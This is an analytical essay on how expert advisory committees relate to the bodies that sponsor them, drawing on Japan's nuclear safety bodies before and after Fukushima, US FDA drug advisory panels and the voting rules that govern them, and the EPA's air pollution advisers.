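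In 1991 the commission set up a working group to look at the question again. The group had five experts and some outside representatives, including employees of TEPCO and Kansai Electric, according to a news report preserved by the Japan Disasters Archive. It knew that the United States had already regulated blackouts. It also knew of blackouts abroad that had lasted up to 36 minutes, according to a translation of its report in the online discussion *Fukushima Management and Government Performance*.

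In October 1992 the commission's secretariat asked the utilities to "write a composition" on why plants need not prepare for blackouts longer than 30 minutes. TEPCO replied that "sufficient safety will be secured" if operators ran their plants properly, and the working group included TEPCO's text in its report, as The Japan Times reported in *Watchdog let utilities justify omitting nuclear plant power supply safety steps* (2012). The commission decided in 1993 that a long blackout was too unlikely to require precautions, and kept that position until the accident. According to TEPCO's analysis, damage to the core of Unit 1 began a little over three hours after the 2011 tsunami.

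The English summary attributes the request to the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, but that agency did not exist in 1992. The Japanese text and documents the commission released in June 2012 attribute it to the commission. Haruki Madarame, who chaired the commission by then, apologised for letting power companies help draft the guideline.

The government influenced the committee's advice by controlling its staff and drafting. The secretariat then belonged to the Science and Technology Agency, which had its own nuclear development programmes, and it chose both the conclusion and who would write the argument for it. Only operators know how often their generators fail, so a committee has to ask them for that information, but it doesn't have to ask them for the argument. Staff who answered to the experts might have asked operators only for the information. A rule that drafts name their writers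 would also have let outside engineers compare TEPCO's reasoning with the American regulations. Either reform would still have needed at least one of the five experts to object, and there is no sign in these accounts that any of them did.

### Ishibashi resigns from the earthquake panel

Ishibashi had warned since 1997 that a large earthquake could cause a reactor accident, with each disaster hampering the response to the other. Madarame once dismissed him as "a nobody in nuclear engineering", according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Beyond Nuclear's *Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission head dismissed seismologist* (2011). The Nuclear Safety Commission nevertheless gave Ishibashi a seat on the panel revising its 1981 earthquake guideline.

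The panel worked for five years. Ishibashi resigned during the last stage, in August 2006. The commission approved the new guideline on 19 September, according to *Revision of Examination Guideline for Seismic Design of Nuclear Power Reactor Facilities*, a summary in the American regulator's files. Ishibashi wrote in *Why worry?* (2007) that the guideline still underestimated how violently the ground might shake under a plant.

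Events supported Ishibashi on that point. Under the new guideline, TEPCO had raised the shaking that Fukushima Daiichi should withstand from 265 gal (a unit of acceleration) to 600 gal, and the 2011 earthquake exceeded the new assumption. It is disputed whether the shaking damaged the reactors before the tsunami arrived. TEPCO and the government blamed the tsunami, but the parliamentary inquiry, which included Ishibashi, would not rule out that the shaking had caused a small coolant leak in Unit 1.

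Resignation is the most visible way for an adviser to dissent, but Ishibashi gave up his vote and his access to the discussion by resigning just before the decision. The commission adopted the text a month later. Resigning gave him a striking way to publicise his objection, but he could already criticise the state publicly as a member. In June 2005, while the panel was still at work, he had used a newspaper column to accuse the state of putting reactor operation before earthquake safety. Resigning puts more pressure on a sponsor when the sponsor needs the member's name to make a report credible, or when several members leave together. Ishibashi had much less leverage because he left alone and some nuclear engineers already regarded him, a seismologist, as an outsider.

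If he had stayed and attached a written dissent, and the commission had been required to explain why it disagreed, utilities and courts would have seen his objection whenever they consulted the guideline. Even so, a stricter guideline might not have made Fukushima safer, because TEPCO did not meet the one it had. The company was due to finish checking its reactors against the new guideline by June 2009, but privately moved the date to January 2016. By March 2011 it had not reinforced Units 1 to 3. The agency knew the work was late and left it to the company to do voluntarily. NAIIC also accuses industry lobbyists of weakening the revision, but the agency's response mattered most at this plant, because the agency could publish a new standard and take credit for it without enforcing it.

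### The warning about the Jogan tsunami

In 869 the Jogan earthquake off north-eastern Japan sent a large tsunami inland, killing about 1,000 people. By the 2000s researchers had evidence that a similar tsunami could happen again.

In 2002 the regulator asked TEPCO to simulate large tsunamis that might reach Fukushima Daiichi, and the company refused, according to court testimony reported in The Japan Times' *Japan scrapped proposed Fukushima tsunami simulation nine years before disaster* (2018). By 2006 both knew that water above the level of the site would cut off all power. The regulator discussed the plant's tsunami defences with TEPCO in private and kept no records, so outsiders could not tell how little was happening.

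In June 2009 Yukinobu Okamura, an earthquake scientist at a government research institute, raised the Jogan tsunami at a meeting of the agency's expert panel on earthquake safety. He asked why TEPCO's assessment had not mentioned it and said, "I find it unacceptable." A TEPCO executive rebuffed him, and the agency accepted the company's interim assessment that year. The seven panel members assigned to study Fukushima Daiichi met 22 times between April 2008 and June 2009, but none was a tsunami expert, according to a Washington Post story excerpted in Hot Air's *Japanese agency dismissed member's worry about tsunami risk to nuke plant* (2011).

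Okamura gave his warning openly, and it entered the record. But the agency had already weakened it by choosing the panel's members and setting its question. The panel was reviewing an interim report on earthquake resistance, and TEPCO was due to deal with tsunamis in its final report, which it had postponed to 2016. Officials could therefore put off acting on the warning without rejecting it.

A different panel design was more likely to help here than in the other two cases, because the science existed, an adviser was willing to press it, and 21 months remained before the tsunami. If the agency had been required to explain its response to advice, it would have had to act or sign a public statement that the Jogan evidence did not matter. If the panel had been able to start its own inquiries, it could have reported on tsunamis without waiting for TEPCO. The water rose to about 14 metres, and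 the main buildings stood at 10 metres. TEPCO probably could not have finished a sea wall in time, but it might have waterproofed some electrical rooms or put spare batteries and generators on higher ground.

Events in the last days before the disaster make it hard to be confident even about that. On 3 March 2011 staff from TEPCO and two other utilities asked the secretariat of a different government panel, the Earthquake Research Committee, to change a draft report warning of another Jogan-type tsunami. The panel softened the wording (*Tsunami alert softened days before 3/11*, The Japan Times, 2012). On 7 March the nuclear agency met TEPCO to discuss the same research. An official remembered the meeting as polite and lasting 30 or 40 minutes.

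### Capture, ignorance or shared belief

NAIIC called the accident "manmade" and described the relationship between regulators and power companies as *regulatory capture*, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. According to NAIIC, the companies knew more than the officials and used their trade federation to delay or weaken new rules, and the officials went along because they also wanted to avoid shutdowns and lawsuits. In 2006 and 2007, the agency asked two utilities to send employees to public meetings to support licensing decisions, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Turmoil at nuclear regulatory agencies in Japan and U.S* (2011).

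The inquiry gives three reasons for the regulators' weakness: they sat inside a ministry that promoted nuclear power, they had less expertise than the companies, and they feared lawsuits over reactors they had already approved. Its English summary states that lack of expertise "resulted in" capture, so pressure may explain less than the word "capture" suggests. Perhaps officials, engineers and managers simply shared a belief that Japanese reactors were safe, and nobody in the agency knew enough to challenge it. TEPCO's behaviour is good evidence for this, since a company that seriously expected a meltdown would have had strong financial reasons to prevent one. TEPCO never included severe accidents on its list of corporate risks, though it did include lower operating rates.

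However, ignorance does not explain why officials asked the utilities in October 1992 for reasons why plants did not need protection from long blackouts. Officials who merely lacked expertise would have asked whether plants needed it. Nor does ignorance explain why the agency resisted better emergency planning partly for the sake of plutonium fuel. The officials' belief that the reactors were safe and their interest in saying so probably reinforced each other. Admitting that an old reactor needed new defences would have given an argument to anyone suing over its original approval, so it was convenient to keep believing that it was safe.

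Kiyoshi Kurokawa, the inquiry's chairman, offered a broader explanation in his English preface, blaming Japanese culture, including "reflexive obedience" and a reluctance to question authority. This is the least persuasive part of the report. Ishibashi and Okamura questioned authority openly, and the American reactor committee withheld its letter on core meltdown in 1966 because its sponsor asked it to.

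If shared belief was part of the problem, moving the regulator out of the ministry could not solve all of it. The inquiry accordingly wanted the new regulator to publish minutes of its dealings with operators and the ministries that promoted nuclear power, hire staff who met international standards, and take advice from outside experts. It also wanted parliament to supervise the regulator through a permanent committee with its own expert advisers.

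### The independent regulator since 2012

The accident made reform politically possible. In surveys cited in APLN's *Japan's Nuclear Safety Governance after Fukushima* (2020), the share of people who thought nuclear power was necessary fell from 49.1% in 2010 to 15.7% in 2011. In September 2012 the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) replaced both the agency and the Nuclear Safety Commission. The NRA has five commissioners and comes under the Environment Ministry, which does not promote nuclear power. It makes binding decisions, so its experts no longer have to persuade a separate regulator to act.

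The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) has used that power against operators. In 2019 it refused to extend the deadline for specialized safety facilities, backup installations meant to limit a radioactive release after a terrorist attack, and Kyushu Electric had to shut a reactor at Sendai the following year. From April 2021 to December 2023 it barred TEPCO from operating the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant because of security failures. In November 2024 it rejected a reactor for the first time, at Tsuruga, because it could not rule out an active fault under the building. A panel of outside geologists had warned of that danger in 2013, and their view prevailed 11 years later. Critics have also thought the NRA too lenient. In 2015 a court in Fukui blocked the restart of two reactors and called the NRA's standards "too gentle". According to JAIF, the industry's association, the NRA's chairman replied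 that the standards were among the strictest in the world, and that he kept saying nuclear power was not absolutely safe in order to avoid the old "safety myth".

The government has returned to expanding nuclear power. Its February 2025 energy plan dropped an earlier promise to reduce dependence on reactors as far as possible. In January 2026, TEPCO restarted a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the company's first restart since the accident. Utilities complain that reviews take too long, and one reactor in Hokkaido received approval in 2025 after 12 years.

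The NRA's clearest setback was a 2023 law, fully in force since June 2025, that moved the limit on reactors' operating lives from the NRA's statute to one that the economy ministry administers. The law also lets operators extend that limit by the years a reactor spent shut down. The commissioners accepted the accompanying safety rules by four votes to one. The dissenter, the geologist Akira Ishiwata, said publicly that the change was not based on new science and did not improve safety. Unlike Ishibashi, he stayed, and he led the geological review that ended in Tsuruga's rejection.

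The NRA still depends on operators for much of its data. In January 2026 it suspended its review of the Hamaoka plant, which Ishibashi had warned about in 1997, after the owner, Chubu Electric, disclosed that it might have understated the potential shaking by improperly selecting earthquake data.

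## US drug advisory panels: votes, voting rules and industry ties

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. Unlike the Atomic Energy Commission or Japan's economy ministry, it has no duty to promote the products it judges. Its officials still face pressure to approve drugs, because drug companies pay fees towards the cost of reviews and patients with few treatments want new ones quickly. Congress must periodically renew the law behind these fees. The November 2026 elections could affect the next renewal, according to RAPS's newsletter *This Week at FDA*. Officials also face some pressure to be cautious, because a drug that harms people discredits the agency that approved it.

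For hard decisions, the FDA can consult one of about 30 advisory committees, usually called panels, whose members are mostly doctors and scientists. Members read briefing papers from the FDA and the company, question both at a public meeting that usually lasts a day, and then vote on questions written by the FDA. The vote does not bind the agency. According to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, most members serve terms of up to four years, and the FDA can add temporary members for a single meeting. The FDA commissioner or the health secretary can remove a member. The panels are therefore embedded committees, although their sponsor is a regulator.

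Panels vote in public on precise questions, so researchers can compare hundreds of votes with the FDA's later decisions. But these comparisons measure only how often the panels and the FDA agreed, and researchers can't tell from the votes what officials wanted beforehand.

### How often the FDA follows its panels

Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) compared the votes at 376 meetings between 2008 and 2015 with what the FDA did next. Of those meetings, 271 concerned new products, 78 concerned new uses of existing ones and 27 concerned safety measures, according to RAPS. The FDA departed from the advice 22% of the time, more often when the panel was divided. In three quarters of the departures it was stricter than the panel, for example by turning down a drug that most members had supported. However, Zhang and colleagues also found the FDA less likely than its panels to adopt new safety measures.

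In *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) examined 409 advisory committee meetings on prescription drugs between 2010 and 2021. They found that the FDA's actions matched 88% of the votes they could compare, and that the agency approved 97% of the new drugs that panels supported but withheld approval from only 67% of those that panels opposed. When the FDA departed from the advice on a new drug, it was usually more permissive than the panel.

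The disagreement is mostly about when to count. The earlier study looked at what the FDA had done within a year of the vote. The headline figures in the later one describe the position on 30 November 2022, on average more than seven years after the vote. Daval and colleagues also give figures for new drugs at one year, so the two dates can be compared:

| Date of count | FDA stricter than the panel | FDA more permissive than the panel | Overall agreement |
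| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One year after the vote | 22 of 149 supported drugs not approved | 8 of 66 opposed drugs approved | 86% |
| 30 November 2022 | 5 of 147 supported drugs not approved | 20 of 60 opposed drugs approved | 88% |

The second row leaves out eight votes that a second meeting on the same drug superseded. After one year, 22 of the 30 departures (73%) were stricter, almost the same share as Zhang and colleagues found. By 2022, 20 of the 25 departures (80%) were more permissive. A company can come back with more data after the FDA turns down its drug, while an approved drug rarely leaves the market. The number of strict departures therefore falls over time, as the FDA approves drugs it first turned down, and the number of permissive ones rises.

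The one-year count is the better guide to whether the FDA heeded its advisers, since both were judging much the same evidence. In the later count, the FDA had approved 26 of the 66 new drugs that panels had opposed by 2022, and it had gone back to a panel about only six of them. All six won the second vote. Half of the 26 approvals took more than 700 days, and new trial results may well have justified them. But the members who had objected usually had no chance to judge whether the new data resolved their objections.

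Much of the 88% agreement could also have arisen by chance. By 2022 panels had supported 71% of the new drugs in the comparison and the FDA had approved 78%. If the FDA's approvals had been unrelated to the votes, it would still have agreed with its panels about 62% of the time (0.71 × 0.78 + 0.29 × 0.22). Daval and colleagues offer three explanations for the remaining agreement. Panels may persuade the FDA, they may predict what it was going to do anyway, or the FDA may organise the meeting to favour the decision it wants.

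The FDA writes the questions its advisory panels vote on. Panels voted that approval of two cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, should wait for the results of further trials, but the FDA approved both before the results arrived. It did wait for further results on a new use of another cancer drug, pembrolizumab, but did not ask the panel to review them.

The FDA has no general duty to explain why it departs from a panel's vote, and it usually doesn't. In 2021 it made an exception after approving aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, against a nearly unanimous vote, and answered the panel's concerns in a "response and rebuttal" section of its medical review. Craven (2022) reports in *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased* that Daval and colleagues recommend this as a model. The FDA wrote the section during a public dispute, which suggests that officials explain themselves when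 staying silent would harm them more than explaining.

### Fewer drugs reach a panel

More than half of the new drugs that the FDA approved in 2010 had gone to an advisory panel first, compared with 59% in 2011 and 6% in 2021. From 2010 to 2021, panels reviewed 114 of the 482 approved drugs and voted against 10. The number of drug panel meetings of all kinds fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021.

A regulator may hold fewer meetings for ordinary reasons. Meetings take staff and companies months of work, and the FDA may have become more selective about which drugs need one. The pandemic may have disrupted planning, though it doesn't explain much, since the FDA could meet by video. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason matters because the FDA has published no criteria for sending a drug to a panel.

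A less comfortable explanation is that the FDA avoids panel votes because they are public, which is also what gives them force. The FDA quotes favourable votes in its announcements, as it did when it authorised a COVID-19 vaccine for children, but an unfavourable vote embarrasses it if it goes ahead anyway. Its vaccine panel declined to endorse a third dose for the general population, and the FDA did not consult the panel again before authorising that dose a few months later. The evidence for avoidance is circumstantial, and most of the decline came before the aducanumab dispute. But a sponsor that decides when its panel meets can avoid objections by not asking for advice, so it doesn't need to suppress or overrule them.

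### Fewer meetings, and panels that don't vote

When the FDA approved boosters for children aged 12 to 15 in early 2022 without consulting its vaccine panel, Marty Makary, who later became FDA commissioner, called this "a slap in the face to science". Under his leadership, panels met even less often. In September 2025, KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* counted seven meetings since Donald Trump's return to office, compared with 22 in the same months of the previous year. George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said the agency "would like to get away" from panels on individual drugs.

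Tidmarsh argued that these panels had become redundant because the FDA had started publishing the letters explaining to companies why it refused their drugs. Publication makes the agency more open, and even critics of the move away from panels welcomed it. But a refusal letter comes after the decision, when outside experts can no longer influence it. The FDA also writes no such letter when it approves a drug, so publication reveals little about approvals that resulted from pressure.

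In 2025 the FDA also went against three of its seven panels, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. It approved two drugs that panels had opposed and rejected one that a panel had supported. From 2020 to 2024 it went against 16% of panels. Seven meetings are too few to show much, because at the old rate three or more departures would happen by chance about 9% of the time.

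Disorder at the FDA probably caused some of the decline. According to an insider quoted by BioSpace, a hiring freeze stopped the agency from recruiting temporary members with the right expertise for a cancer panel in May 2025. Tidmarsh resigned as head of the drug centre that November, and by April 2026 the centre had its fifth head in 16 months.

Not all companies welcomed the change. A health department spokesman said that industry leaders had called the meetings costly and slow. But *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings* reports that several companies had publicly asked for a meeting, and that at least three said the FDA had told them to prepare for a panel and then changed its mind. A public hearing can protect companies from arbitrary refusals as well as patients from careless approvals. The companies' position resembles that of General Electric, which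 in 1957 supported a firm legal status for the reactor safety committee.

Makary meanwhile held a new kind of meeting, which the FDA calls an expert panel. In July 2025 one panel discussed whether to remove the most serious warning from the labels of menopause hormone treatments, and another that summer discussed antidepressants in pregnancy. According to *Experts argue recent FDA expert panels may violate FACA requirements* (Craven, 2026), these panels differ from the older ones in that members attend one meeting, give short individual talks, answer no set question and do not vote, and the FDA does not screen them for conflicts of interest. Diana Zuckerman, who runs a health research group and attended the hormone meeting, told KFF Health News that the organisers "didn't want to hear from anyone who disagreed with them". In November the FDA asked manufacturers to drop the warnings, and Makary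 said the change was based on the panel.

The change may have been right, but this meeting is poor evidence either way. The organisers knew the speakers' views in advance, so the meeting would have gone much the same if the warning had been justified.

FDA officials told GAO that the Federal Advisory Committee Act does not cover these panels. They can cite a 1993 appeals court decision that applies the Act only to groups asked for collective advice, since the FDA's website describes the speakers as offering individual recommendations. Craven reports that Joseph Daval and Aaron Kesselheim call this a loophole and think a court might close it. They also doubt that the FDA can simply stop convening panels on new drugs, because a separate law requires them at "appropriate intervals". Genevieve Kanter, a health policy researcher at the University of Southern California, agrees that the panels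 of individual speakers are probably unlawful. But she doubts that anyone has enough to gain from a lawsuit, or that winning one would stop the FDA from using such panels to justify policies it has already chosen.

The FDA's older advisory panels resumed reviewing drug applications on 30 April 2026, after a nine-month gap, when its cancer advisers met to discuss two AstraZeneca drugs. In BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’*, one consultant called this a restart "in a narrow sense" because officials still seemed sceptical of panels and the pool of outside experts was small. In July the gene therapy panel met to vote on treatments for Duchenne muscular dystrophy and melanoma, according to RAPS.

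The same month, another panel voted on four peptides, short chains of amino acids that wellness influencers recommend for healing wounds, losing weight and other purposes. Three years earlier, the FDA had barred pharmacies from making them to order because of safety concerns. The panel narrowly recommended lifting the ban on all four, although nobody had rigorously tested them for these uses (Fidler, 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*). Before the meeting, FDA staff had raised concerns inside the agency about conflicts of interest, according to RAPS. The panel's advice went against the FDA's established position but suited Kennedy, the health secretary, who had embraced the peptides. As with the vaccine panel that Kennedy appointed, disagreement with the agency is therefore weak evidence of independence. The close votes are better evidence, because nearly half the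 members were prepared to oppose a change that the secretary wanted.

In September the FDA began recruiting members for vacancies across its committees, which it describes as independent bodies (FDA, 2026). It is uncertain who will choose the new members. An acting commissioner announced the recruitment, and on 1 December Gardner (2026) reported that Sara Brenner had been chosen to take over, also as acting commissioner. Some analysts expected the FDA to have no permanent head for the rest of Trump's term.

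### What changed when members voted at once

Until 2007, panel members voted one at a time and gave their reasons as they voted. On 1 August 2007 the FDA switched to simultaneous voting to stop early voters from swaying later ones. Members now press buttons and explain their votes only after seeing the tally.

Economists call this effect *herding*, and it can happen even when experts aren't timid. Suppose that a drug is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that each expert's private judgment is right 70% of the time. The first two experts think it unsafe and vote no. The third thinks it safe. Based on that judgment alone, the drug would be 70% likely to be safe, but the two earlier judgments against it lower the chance to 30%, so a sensible third expert votes no. The fourth learns nothing from that vote, because the third expert would have voted no in any case. The fourth and every later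 expert are therefore in the same position as the third, and a panel could vote 12 to 0 based on only two people's judgments.

*Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2019) estimated how often panel members followed earlier votes against their own assessment. It used a statistical model and the 2007 switch away from sequential voting to separate the influence of earlier votes from members' own views. About half the members were willing to herd in this way, but only about 9% of sequential votes were herd votes, because earlier votes often agreed with the member's own view or were too mixed to follow. On a panel of 15, a typical size in recent years, that is one or two votes, which seldom reverse a result but can easily make a divided panel look unanimous.

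*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* (*Management Science*), a larger study of the switch, covers 563 meetings on drugs and medical devices from 1999 to 2016. Panels voted unanimously on about 45% of questions before the switch and 26% after it. Some of that fall came from changes in the products, questions and members, and after adjusting for these the study estimates a fall from 44.5% to 32.1%, or about 12 points instead of 19.

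The researchers propose a different reason for the change. Under sequential voting, members can learn what colleagues think by waiting for their votes, so they have less reason to question them beforehand. Under simultaneous voting, the discussion is their last chance to find out before they vote. To test this, the researchers used software that assigns each word a position in a space of 100 dimensions, with words of similar meaning close together, and measured the spread of the words in each transcript. The spread increased after the switch, by roughly 3% in the average dimension. The share of questions that members put to a named colleague rose from 8.0% to 9.9%, and quieter members spoke more.

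When the researchers added the breadth of discussion to their model of unanimous votes, it accounted for about half of the switch's effect, and the rest was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. That doesn't rule out herding, since a real effect can be too small for the data to detect.

The estimated effects of herding and discussion may each include some of the other. Newham and Midjord estimate herding from the difference between votes before and after the switch to simultaneous voting, so if members also began to discuss drugs differently, the estimate may include part of that change. In the transcripts, a difficult drug may produce both a wide-ranging discussion and a divided vote, which would make discussion look more important than it was. If herding were the only problem, committee members could write down their votes before anyone spoke. But if discussion matters too,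 they should talk first and then vote simultaneously, as FDA panels now do.

The larger study also looked at what later happened to the drugs that panels had recommended and the FDA had approved. It counted withdrawals for reasons of safety or effectiveness, and boxed warnings, the most serious kind that the FDA puts on a label:

| Later event | Panel voted sequentially | Panel voted simultaneously |
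| --- | --- | --- |
| Withdrawn or discontinued | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| First boxed warning after approval | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |
| Stronger boxed warning after approval | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) |

General caution does not explain the improvement, because panels recommended 67% of drugs before the switch and 72% after it. But the numbers are small, and the newer drugs had spent less time on the market, so problems had less time to emerge. When the researchers adjusted for this, only the fall in first boxed warnings was statistically significant. The estimate for withdrawals still favoured the new rule and the one for stronger warnings favoured the old rule, but both were too imprecise to support a conclusion.

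Even the fall in first warnings may have another explanation. Before the switch, 27 of the 70 drugs (39%) had a boxed warning when they went on sale, and afterwards 77 of 145 (53%) did. A drug that starts with a boxed warning can't receive its first one later. Panels may have become better at spotting risks in time, as the study suggests, or the FDA may have become more willing to attach warnings for reasons unrelated to the voting rule.

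A before-and-after comparison cannot settle whether the new voting rule caused these differences. Every panel switched on the same day, so none kept the old rule as a control group. The FDA was also tightening its conflict-of-interest rules around that time. The researchers tried to exclude other causes by looking only at the three years on either side of the switch, and by comparing meetings with the same chair and panels with mostly the same members. Their main results on discussion and unanimity held up. These checks make slow trends and new chairs or members unlikely explanations, but they can't exclude another sudden change in 2007.

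At best, the new rule protects members from pressure to conform to their colleagues, but not from pressure from the sponsor. It may also slightly reduce the panel's influence. According to the same study, the FDA follows 97.4% of unanimous recommendations and 81.8% of divided ones. If those rates stayed fixed while unanimity fell from 45% to 26%, the FDA would follow about 86% of recommendations instead of 89%. This probably overestimates the loss, because the FDA presumably follows many unanimous votes simply because the evidence is clear. The loss also seems acceptable, since a unanimous vote that partly results from herding misleads the officials who rely on it.

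### What financial ties do to votes

In April 2025 FDA Commissioner Marty Makary announced that the agency would remove industry representatives from its panels wherever the law allowed. The industry representatives on the panels that review opioid painkillers had no vote. The research on conflicts of interest concerns the voting members, many of whom have consulted for drug companies, run trials for them or owned their shares.

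Before each meeting, members disclose their interests, and FDA staff either exclude those with a conflict or let them take part because the panel needs their expertise. GAO examined 17 meetings on opioids between 2018 and 2025, to which the FDA invited an average of about 29 members each. Members had to stand aside 15 times, one member received a waiver for a financial conflict, and the FDA cleared seven cases in which a member might appear partial. Studies of votes therefore cover only members the FDA allowed to take part, and could miss the effect of the most serious conflicts.

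Among those members, researchers have found that industry ties have modest and inconsistent effects on votes. A team led by Peter Lurie at the consumer group Public Citizen studied 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004 and found only a "weak relationship" between some types of conflict of interest and votes, according to Pink Sheet, a trade publication. Excluding the members with conflicts would not have changed any outcome.

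Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, used a much larger dataset of 1,379 members. It covered 15 years and almost 16,000 votes, according to a summary by the Milbank Memorial Fund (2016), which publishes the journal in which the paper appeared. Members seemed to favour a company when they had financial ties to it alone, but those with ties to several companies showed no such bias. Cooper and Golec, in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found that members with a conflict were slightly more likely to vote for approval under the FDA's own narrow measure of conflicts, but significantly less likely to under a broader measure.

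These results are easier to reconcile if different kinds of ties affect votes differently. A member whose only client is the applicant has a reason to vote yes. A member who also advises the applicant's competitors has reasons to vote either way, and may just be a specialist whom every company wants to hire. A study that compares all members with ties to those without can miss the effect of ties to the applicant alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that members without ties vote yes 65% of the time. Of 10 members with ties only to the applicant, 8 vote yes, and of 30 with ties to several companies, 18 do. Together, 26 of the 40 members with ties vote yes, which is also 65%. The study would find no difference, even though members with ties only to the applicant voted yes 80% of the time.

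Companies hire the leading specialists in a disease to run their trials, and the FDA wants the same people on its panels. Cooper and Golec found that members' characteristics, including their expertise, influenced votes more strongly than financial ties did. In the *Management Science* study, panels whose members had larger financial conflicts held somewhat broader discussions. The researchers suggest that the FDA grants exceptions only to people with rare knowledge, so a strict ban could exclude some of a panel's best-informed members. But members with company ties may also bring in the company's arguments, so a broader discussion is not necessarily fairer. Pham-Kanter's result suggests a narrower rule, under which the FDA would exclude people whose only ties are to the applicant and accept some of those who work for many firms.

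Nobody outside the FDA can currently check how it draws these lines. In 2012 Congress required the agency to publish guidance on financial conflicts, but it had not finalised any by March 2026. The FDA publishes its waivers for financial conflicts but not its decisions on people who might only appear biased. Its officials told GAO that federal ethics rules generally prohibit publishing those decisions.

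Money can also reach members indirectly. Panels include a patient representative and a consumer representative, who are rarely on a company's payroll but often help run charities that companies fund. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) covers 234 voting meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of them, at least one of these representatives was active in a group that received drug-company money. At 11%, the money came from the company whose drug was under review, and the representatives often did not disclose the link at the meeting. The study did not test whether these members voted differently. They hold only one or two votes on a panel, but those could decide a close result.

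All this research concerns ties to companies. There is much less evidence on members' dependence on the agency that sponsors their committee. The closest is *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which compared permanent members with the temporary ones whom the FDA picks for a particular meeting. Temporary members cast half of the votes at the 88 meetings studied. The FDA's eventual action matched the majority view of temporary members at 77 meetings and that of permanent members at 71, a difference that could be due to chance.

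At 12 meetings, only the permanent members' majority differed from the FDA's action, and at seven of those it had opposed a drug that the FDA went on to approve. At just one meeting, only the temporary members' majority opposed a drug that the FDA approved. The FDA may choose temporary members who share its inclinations. But it picks them for their knowledge of the disease, and specialists who treat the patients may have better reasons than other doctors to accept a drug's risks. Newham and Midjord found temporary members more prone to herding, so some may have deferred to colleagues who voted before them, though that would not explain votes cast after 2007. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to know how the FDA finds and selects its temporary members, which Chaudhry and colleagues list as a question for future work.

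## US air pollution advisers and the Environmental Protection Agency

The FDA can avoid a panel's objection by not calling a meeting. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has less freedom with its air pollution advisers, because Congress has set in law when they must give advice, what kinds of people the committee must include and how the agency must respond. Few advisory committees anywhere have stronger legal protection. Yet since 2021 two successive administrations, one from each party, have each dismissed every member at once.

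EPA has no promotional mandate, since the Clean Air Act requires it to protect public health. The pressure on its advisers comes from changes of political leadership. The President appoints EPA's administrator, and since 2006 Republican administrators have kept the annual limit on fine soot unchanged, while Democratic ones have lowered it. The same committee may therefore advise an administrator who wants to keep a limit and, a few years later, one who wants to tighten it. When the administrator wants to keep the limit, unwelcome advice is a call for more regulation.

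### Two committees and a duty to explain

The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, which Congress created in 1977, has seven members. The EPA administrator appoints them and must include at least one physician, one member of the National Academy of Sciences and one person representing state air pollution agencies. Every five years the committee must review the national limits on six common pollutants, including ozone, lead and fine particles, and recommend any changes. Its advice is due about a year before EPA's deadline for reviewing the same limits.

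EPA's Science Advisory Board dates from 1978 and advises on the science behind the agency's rules in general. It is much larger than the air committee, with a chair and 36 members when EPA announced its current membership in 2026. The air committee's chair also sits on the board.

The air committee has one protection that the board lacks. If EPA sets a limit that differs "in any important respect" from the committee's recommendations, it must publish its reasons. Challenges to a national limit must go to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. Its judges defer heavily to EPA on technical questions. They review whether the agency considered the relevant factors and explained its conclusion reasonably, but do not decide whether the committee was right.

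Another legal rule makes the committee's membership worth fighting over. The Supreme Court held in 2001 that EPA may not consider cost when it sets these limits, which must protect health with "an adequate margin of safety". An administrator who thinks a stricter limit would be too expensive must instead argue that the evidence of harm is too weak, and the committee's opinion carries great weight in that scientific dispute.

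### The limit of 15 micrograms

Fine particles, or PM2.5, are less than 2.5 micrometres across and come from engines, power stations, fires and other sources. Studies link them to heart disease, lung damage and early death. In 1997 EPA limited their annual average concentration to 15 micrograms per cubic metre of air. In 2006 the committee advised lowering this to 13 or 14, and EPA's own staff had also made a case for a stricter standard. The administrator kept the annual limit at 15 but cut the separate daily limit from 65 to 35.

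States and environmental groups sued and won. In *American Farm Bureau Federation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2009), the D.C. Circuit found two main faults in the agency's reasoning. One was that EPA had set the annual limit using only studies of long-term exposure. The committee had pointed to studies of short-term exposure in Phoenix, Santa Clara County and eight Canadian cities, which found harm in places whose annual average was already below 15. EPA did not dispute those findings but replied that short-term studies were "more appropriate" for setting the daily limit. The committee had already explained that a daily limit of 35 would not be enough, because it would require little or nothing of cities that have fairly dirty air all year but rarely exceed 35 on any single day.

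The judges' other criticism was that EPA had too hastily dismissed two studies on children's health. A study in southern California had found that children's lungs grew more slowly where the air held more fine particles, even below 15 micrograms. EPA set it aside as the only study of its kind, although an earlier study of 24 cities had reached compatible results.

The committee had publicly resisted its sponsor, and the court's ruling turned its advice into a legal problem for the agency. But the judges left the limit in force when they sent it back to EPA to reconsider, and EPA did not lower it to 12 until 2013, seven years after the committee's advice.

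The court also refused to consider a letter that the committee had sent on 29 September 2006, shortly after the administrator signed the rule, because judges review the record the agency had when it made its decision. A committee that makes its strongest protest only after the decision can therefore influence the public but not the lawsuit.

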